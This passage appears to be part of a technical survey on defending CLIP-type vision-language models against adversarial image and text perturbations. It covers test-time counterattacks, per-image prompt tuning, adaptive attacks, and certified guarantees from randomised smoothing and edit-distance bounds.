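To spare clean images, TTC first adds random noise and measures how far the embedding moves relative to its length. Xing and colleagues found that attacked images move unusually little under weak noise, which they call false stability. They explain this by saying that PGD has already moved the image in the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive, and random noise moves it very little in those directions. If the embedding moves by at least 20% of its length, TTC keeps the random noise and stops. Otherwise it runs two PGD steps, or five against stronger attacks, and takes a weighted average of the perturbations from all steps. With two steps,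 the last one gets 87% of the weight.

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over 16 datasets with a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32. Xing and colleagues trained the TeCoA and FARE encoders themselves on TinyImageNet, at the same budget as the attack.

| Method | Clean, 1/255 setting | Attacked at 1/255 | Clean, 4/255 setting | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.5 | 2.7 | 61.5 | 0.1 |
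| TeCoA | 40.3 | 26.5 | 35.6 | 10.0 |
| FARE | 51.0 | 20.0 | 46.2 | 3.7 |
| Averaging over flips and crops | 61.8 | 33.3 | 61.8 | 7.8 |
| TTC | 59.8 | 39.2 | 56.0 | 20.6 |

TTC has the best score under both attacks, but the comparison is unequal. The attacker knew each model's weights, which contain the whole defence for TeCoA and FARE, but did not know that TTC would add a counterattack. TTC also reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five, a large loss that is not visible in its average clean accuracy.

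TTC can run on top of a fine-tuned encoder. At 1/255 it raised FARE from 20.0% to 33.9% but TeCoA only from 26.5% to 29.1%. Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to TeCoA's lower sensitivity to small pixel changes, which limits the counterattack's effect.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, argue that TTC searches too narrowly, because it follows only the gradient at the attacked image. Their method, DOC (directional orthogonal counterattack), adds a random direction $r_\perp$ at right angles to the normalised gradient $g$, and carries part of each step over to the next:

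$$d=g+\lambda r_\perp,\qquad m_t=\mu m_{t-1}+(1-\mu)d.$$

The counterattack then steps along the signs of $m_t$. DOC also replaces TTC's yes-or-no test with a gradual one. It averages the change in the embedding's direction over several noisy copies of the image and uses the result to set the strength of the counterattack. The paper's text associates a large change with an attacked image, but its formula gives images with a large change a weaker counterattack. The formula is consistent with Xing and colleagues' finding, so the text is probably wrong.

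At 4/255, DOC's accuracy averaged 31.0% over the same 16 datasets, compared with 21.2% for TTC. The wider search accounts for nearly all of the gain, since the new test alone raised accuracy by only about two points. The test helped mainly on clean images, where accuracy rose from 55.7% to 58.2%. The AutoAttack results are less clear, because the paper gives DOC's average as 17.1% in one place and about 25.9% in another.

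*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) continues this line with counterattacks guided by several views of the image.

### Prompt tuning for each image: R-TPT and TAME

An attacker's noise is tuned to one arrangement of pixels, so cropping or distorting the image weakens the attack. *R-TPT* (robust test-time prompt tuning; Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) makes 64 cropped or distorted views of the image. It selects the views with the most confident predictions and takes one gradient step on the prompt's context words, which start as "a photo of a". It then combines the predictions of all the views.

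Earlier prompt tuning minimised the entropy of the average prediction $\bar p$. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when one class has all the probability. Sheng and colleagues split this objective over the selected views $\mathcal{B}$:

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{B}}\big[H(p^b)+\mathrm{KL}(p^b\,\|\,\bar p)\big].$$

The second term pulls the prediction for every view towards the average. Suppose the model labels the attacked photograph "cat" with 99% confidence but weakly favours "dog" for most cropped views. The confident wrong prediction shifts the average towards "cat", and the second term pulls the predictions for the cropped views the same way. R-TPT therefore drops this term and makes the model more confident in its prediction for each view separately.

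R-TPT combines the predictions by giving more weight to views whose embeddings lie close to those of their nearest neighbours. The attacked original usually lies far from the others, so it gets almost no weight.

In the ablation, most of the protection comes from combining views and little from tuning the prompt. These figures are percentages averaged over eight datasets with CLIP ResNet-50.

| Version | Clean | Attacked |
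|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.2 | 2.4 |
| Prompt tuning only | 55.2 | 3.6 |
| Plain average of views | 50.6 | 41.3 |
| Weighted average of views | 51.6 | 44.3 |
| Weighted average and prompt tuning | 53.7 | 45.8 |

One of the eight datasets, Aircraft, has identical clean and attacked scores for every method, even undefended CLIP, so the attack evidently had no effect there. Without Aircraft, CLIP averages 0.5% under attack and R-TPT averages 49.9%, so the error doesn't make R-TPT look better than it is.

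The same paper's comparison with fine-tuned encoders is harder to trust. A TeCoA model has 13.1% accuracy under attack in one table and 32.2% in another, although the clean scores and stated attack budget are the same. The higher figure may come from adversarial images that Sheng and colleagues prepared against ordinary CLIP rather than the TeCoA model.

The 64 views make R-TPT slow. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) measured 916 seconds per 1,000 images for R-TPT, 21 for TTC and 4 for undefended CLIP. Using 16 views instead of 64 cuts the time by about two-thirds and lowers robust accuracy by only one point in Sheng and colleagues' test. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) uses the model's attention to choose better views and reports a 5.0-point gain over R-TPT on ViT-B/32.

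*TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires more preparation. It inserts learned vectors into both encoders as prompts. Adversarial training on ImageNet produces five sets of these vectors, called experts, and a small network mixes them differently for each image. For each test image, TAME makes 255 further views, keeps the tenth with the most confident predictions and updates the prompts in one step. The update makes the average prediction more certain. It also moves the mean and variance of each layer's features towards values recorded on ImageNet, half of them with ordinary prompts and half with adversarially trained ones. TAME then resets the prompts before the next image. Without this reset, robust accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.7% to 0.1%.

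Matching the ImageNet statistics matters most. On ImageNet, the trained prompts alone reached 25.3%. Adding the certainty objective raised this to 30.5%, while adding feature matching instead raised it to 57.6%. ImageNet is the most favourable dataset for this test because the recorded statistics come from it. On the EuroSAT satellite images, TAME scored 26.5%, lower than the 36.2% scored by its simpler predecessor, TAPT.

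With ViT-B/16, TAME's accuracy under PGD, averaged over 11 datasets, was 51.6% at 1/255, 40.6% at 2/255 and 18.3% at 4/255. Using four update steps instead of one raised the accuracy at 4/255 to 28.8%.

### Assumptions about the noise

| Defence | What it relies on | Budgets tested | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Attacked embeddings barely move under weak random noise | L-infinity, 1/255 and 4/255 | Yes, by Su and Balogh |
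| DOC | As TTC | L-infinity, mainly 4/255 | None reported |
| R-TPT | Cropping and distortion weaken the noise | "1.0" and "4.0", norm not named | None reported |
| TAME | Noise shifts feature statistics that prompts can restore | L-infinity, 1/255 to 4/255 | None reported |

None of the four papers reports results for a fixed L2 budget. Sheng and colleagues tested R-TPT against Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, whose original versions look for the smallest successful L2 perturbation. R-TPT kept 51.6% and 54.7% accuracy, respectively, on a set of flower photographs. But an attack that seeks the smallest perturbation moves the image only just across the decision boundary, so slight cropping can easily bring it back.

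False stability should also occur under L2 attacks, since they follow the same gradient. It may not occur with a universal perturbation, because the attacker did not fit it to the specific image. Cropped views might help against a patch if some of them exclude it. These guesses would be easy to test.

*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that accuracy with averaging over transformed copies falls to single digits by a noise strength of 4/255 and to nearly zero at 16/255. It attributes the drop to fixed settings, which stop working once the attack exceeds the strength they were chosen for.

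### When the attacker knows the defence

*FPT-Noise* (2025), another counterattack method, explicitly makes the usual assumption of a gray-box attacker, who has the weights and gradients but is unaware of any test-time defence. This is reasonable for a secret defence, but all these methods are public. An adaptive attacker would include the defence in the optimisation, targeting the image that CLIP receives after the defence has acted.

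Xing and colleagues describe an adaptive attack on TTC in their appendix but give no results. The attack approximates the counterattack with a single step and follows the gradient through that step. Su and Balogh ran two adaptive attacks at 4/255 on six datasets. TTC's average accuracy fell from 16.5% to 1.3% under the stronger attack and to 2.8% under the other. It matters little here that Su and Balogh were promoting a rival defence, because a successful attack is evidence whoever runs it.

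The ATAC defence compares an image's embedding with those of five flipped or rotated copies. If the differences all point the same way, it moves the embedding a long way in the direction from the copies to the image. Against PGD at 4/255, ATAC averaged 80.9% accuracy over 13 datasets, although its clean accuracy was only 60.2%. An attacker can leave the image unaltered, so accuracy under the strongest attack cannot exceed clean accuracy. This ordinary test therefore overstated ATAC's robustness.

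Su and Balogh explain that an untargeted attack moves the embedding directly away from the right class, which reveals where that class lies. On six datasets, enlarging the budget to 127.5/255 raised ATAC's accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7%. Stopping PGD as soon as it fooled CLIP lowered accuracy to 54.1%, and targeting a chosen wrong class lowered it to 35.4%. The stronger adaptive attack lowered ATAC's accuracy from 76.7% to 7.2% on a set of six datasets that shared only two with the first set.

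TAME's results show a milder sign of the same problem. With ViT-B/16, it scored 51.6% under PGD and 54.1% under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack did more damage to undefended CLIP. R-TPT and TAPT show the same reversal. The attacks probably targeted a model that differs from the defended one, so their usual order of strength no longer holds. An adaptive attack on R-TPT or TAME would average its gradient over many random views. Until someone runs one, these defences' scores measure protection against an attacker who does not know the defence.

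### Altered text

TTC and DOC change only the image, so they do not alter the embedding of a search query that an attacker has edited, such as "a dqg runs along the beach".

R-TPT and TAME adjust the text side, but they treat the class names as correct. If an attacker changes "dog" to "dig" in the class list, making the prediction more certain may only raise CLIP's confidence in a wrong answer. Sheng and colleagues tried six prompt templates, but the attacker used these as guesses at the prompt when preparing the image, and the user's prompt was not altered. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TAME mainly addresses attacks on the image.

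Against a joint attack, these defences can therefore remove at most the damage caused by the altered image. Because TTC needs only the image encoder, a defender could combine it with a robust text encoder such as LEAF, or run it in front of a generative VLM. R-TPT and TAME measure certainty over a list of classes, so they would need a substitute for that list to work with a generative VLM.

### Randomised smoothing

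Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves an L2 radius within which no perturbation can change that answer. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence.

Let $f$ be any classifier, and let $\eta$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel value. Suppose that for an image $x$, $f(x+\eta)$ is "dog" with probability $p>1/2$. The attacker adds $\delta$ to the image, which shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. The defender wants to know how far this shift can lower the probability of "dog".

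It falls furthest if $f$ answers "dog" on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$ and gives another answer on the side towards which $\delta$ points. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. Along the direction of $\delta$, the noise is an ordinary normal variable. Let $\Phi$ be the standard normal distribution function. Before the attack, the boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the centre of the cloud, because that is the distance at which a share $p$ of the copies falls on the "dog" side. The attack moves the centre $\|\delta\|_2$ closer to the boundary, so the new probability of "dog" is at least

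$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half, and "dog" still wins the vote, as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. On a 224-pixel colour image, the largest L-infinity ball inside this L2 ball has a radius of $0.64/388$, or about 0.42/255. The proof therefore does not cover changing every pixel value by one level.

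The defender has to estimate $p$ from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as "dog", the lower bound on $p$ at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the radius shrinks to 0.56. Even if all copies in a sample of 100,000 agree, the radius at that confidence is only about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 with $\sigma=0.5$. Covering Croce and colleagues' L2 budget of 3 would therefore require stronger noise, and covering every L-infinity perturbation of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1.

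Stronger noise can give a larger proven radius but makes the image harder to recognise. Noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has an L2 norm of about 194 on a 224×224-pixel image, some 300 times the radius of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifier on noisy images. Their ImageNet model classified 49% of the images correctly with a proven radius of at least 0.5, a figure called its certified accuracy at that radius. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% without retraining the classifier. They first removed the noise with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

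### Smoothing CLIP-type models

Smoothing works with any classifier, so it also applies to CLIP with a fixed set of prompts. However, CLIP was not trained on images with the heavy noise that smoothing adds. For medical vision-language models, *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) learns prompts that suit noisy images while leaving both encoders unchanged. It can learn them from a few labelled examples or from the test image alone, and one model works at several noise levels. The tests covered three medical models and six datasets.

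The proof applies directly to prompts learned in advance, because they are part of $f$. Tuning the prompt on each incoming image is harder to certify, because the proof compares votes by the same classifier on the original and the altered image. If the system would tune a different prompt for the altered image, a certificate for the original prompt does not cover that image.

A CLIP user can define new classes at any time, but each new set of prompts creates a new classifier, and certifying each one from scratch takes a lot of computation. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (Nirala, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) starts from a set of prompts that already has a certificate and estimates how often the new prompts change the answer on noisy copies of the image. If "dog" won with probability 0.90 and the answers differ on at most 2% of copies, it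 still wins with probability at least 0.88, which gives a certified radius of 0.59 with $\sigma=0.5$. The image embeddings don't depend on the prompts, so the method stores and reuses them instead of running the image encoder again. This makes certification about a hundred times faster. A further shortcut replaces the stored embeddings with a normal distribution fitted to them, but this is an approximation, so the strict guarantee no longer holds.

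### Certified training for several norms

Certified training calculates a proven upper limit on the loss over the whole budget, layer by layer, and trains the network to lower that limit instead of attacking each training image. The result depends heavily on the norm. Enyi Jiang, David Cheung and Gagandeep Singh report in *Towards Universal Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) that an image classifier with certified L-infinity training had only 6.0% certified accuracy under L2, and that one with certified L2 training had 0% under L-infinity.

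CURE trains on the limits for both norms, for example by adding them or by using the larger one. This raises the share of images certified under both.

A certified accuracy of 0% means that the calculation could not prove any image safe. Attacks may still fail on some images, because the calculation may be too conservative. The limits also become looser with more layers, so this kind of training has mostly used networks far smaller than CLIP. Smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only the classifier's answers. LipSim, the similarity metric with limited sensitivity to L2 changes, avoids it through the design of its layers.

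### Guarantees for character edits

A defender can check every possible single-character edit to a short caption. If the attacker may use only lower-case letters and spaces, "A dog runs along the beach" has 1,405 neighbours at Levenshtein distance one. LEAF embeds several times that many sentences in a single training step. If the right photograph ranks first for all the neighbours, no single edit within those rules can change the result. A 250-character news item has about 13,000 neighbours, which is still few enough to check.

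Larger edit budgets allow too many strings to check one by one. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, instead limits how much one edit can change a classifier's scores. If an edit can reduce the winning class's lead by at most 1, then two edits cannot overturn a lead of 2.5. The paper's classifier had a verified accuracy on AG-News of 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. It is a convolutional network built for this purpose, and the method does not carry over directly to CLIP's transformer.

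Smoothing also works on text, with random deletions in place of Gaussian noise. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes each character with probability $q$, classifies many shortened copies and takes a vote. Suppose an attacker replaces $k$ characters. With probability $q^k$, the deletions remove all of them, and what remains is the same as it would have been without the attack. The winning probability $p$ can therefore fall by at most $1-q^k$, and the same limit holds for insertions and deletions. The answer is safe if

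$$p-(1-q^k)>\tfrac12.$$

With $q=0.9$ and $p=0.95$, this covers five edits. That is useful for long inputs. *RS-Del* certified a malware detector at 91% accuracy for up to 128 edited bytes. But deleting 90% of the characters in a 26-character caption leaves two or three. Certifying even one edit requires $q$ to exceed one half, which would make most captions unreadable.

Certificates against word replacement usually assume a fixed list of synonyms for each word. They do not cover replacements outside that list, and they are less meaningful if the synonyms are poorly chosen.

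### A joint certificate

Separate certificates for the image and the text do not guarantee robustness to a joint attack, because each holds only if the other input is unaltered. A change to the image and a change to the text that are harmless separately can still cause an error together.

The defender can instead apply both kinds of noise in the same vote. Let $p$ be the probability that the right answer wins when the image has Gaussian noise and the text has random deletions. An image perturbation of norm $r$ lowers this to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, and $k$ edits then subtract at most $1-q^k$. The answer is therefore safe under both changes if

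$$r<\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac32-q^k\right)\right].$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p=0.9$ and $q=0.7$, the radius is 0.64 if the text is unaltered and 0.22 if the attacker may also make one edit to it. Getting $p=0.9$ is the hard part, because the model has to answer correctly from a very noisy image and less than a third of the characters.

For short captions, checking every edit is more promising. The defender embeds the noisy copies of the image once, embeds all 1,405 edited captions, and calculates a smoothing radius for each caption. The smallest radius holds for every permitted edit combined with any image perturbation within that radius. The repeated estimates require stricter confidence limits, but with 10,000 noisy copies and $p$ near 0.9 this lowers the radius by only about 0.01. If even one edit makes the caption fail on the clean image, there is usually no certificate,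 so the text encoder needs to be robust already.

*MMCert* (2024) is the nearest published method to a proven guarantee against joint image and text attacks. It certifies models with two inputs by voting over predictions from random subsets of each, and was tested on road segmentation and emotion recognition. The guarantee holds if the attacker changes no more than a set number of elements in each input, such as pixels in a colour image and in a depth image. It does not cover an L2 budget on the image together with character edits to a caption, and it is unclear whether anyone has certified CLIP against that combination.
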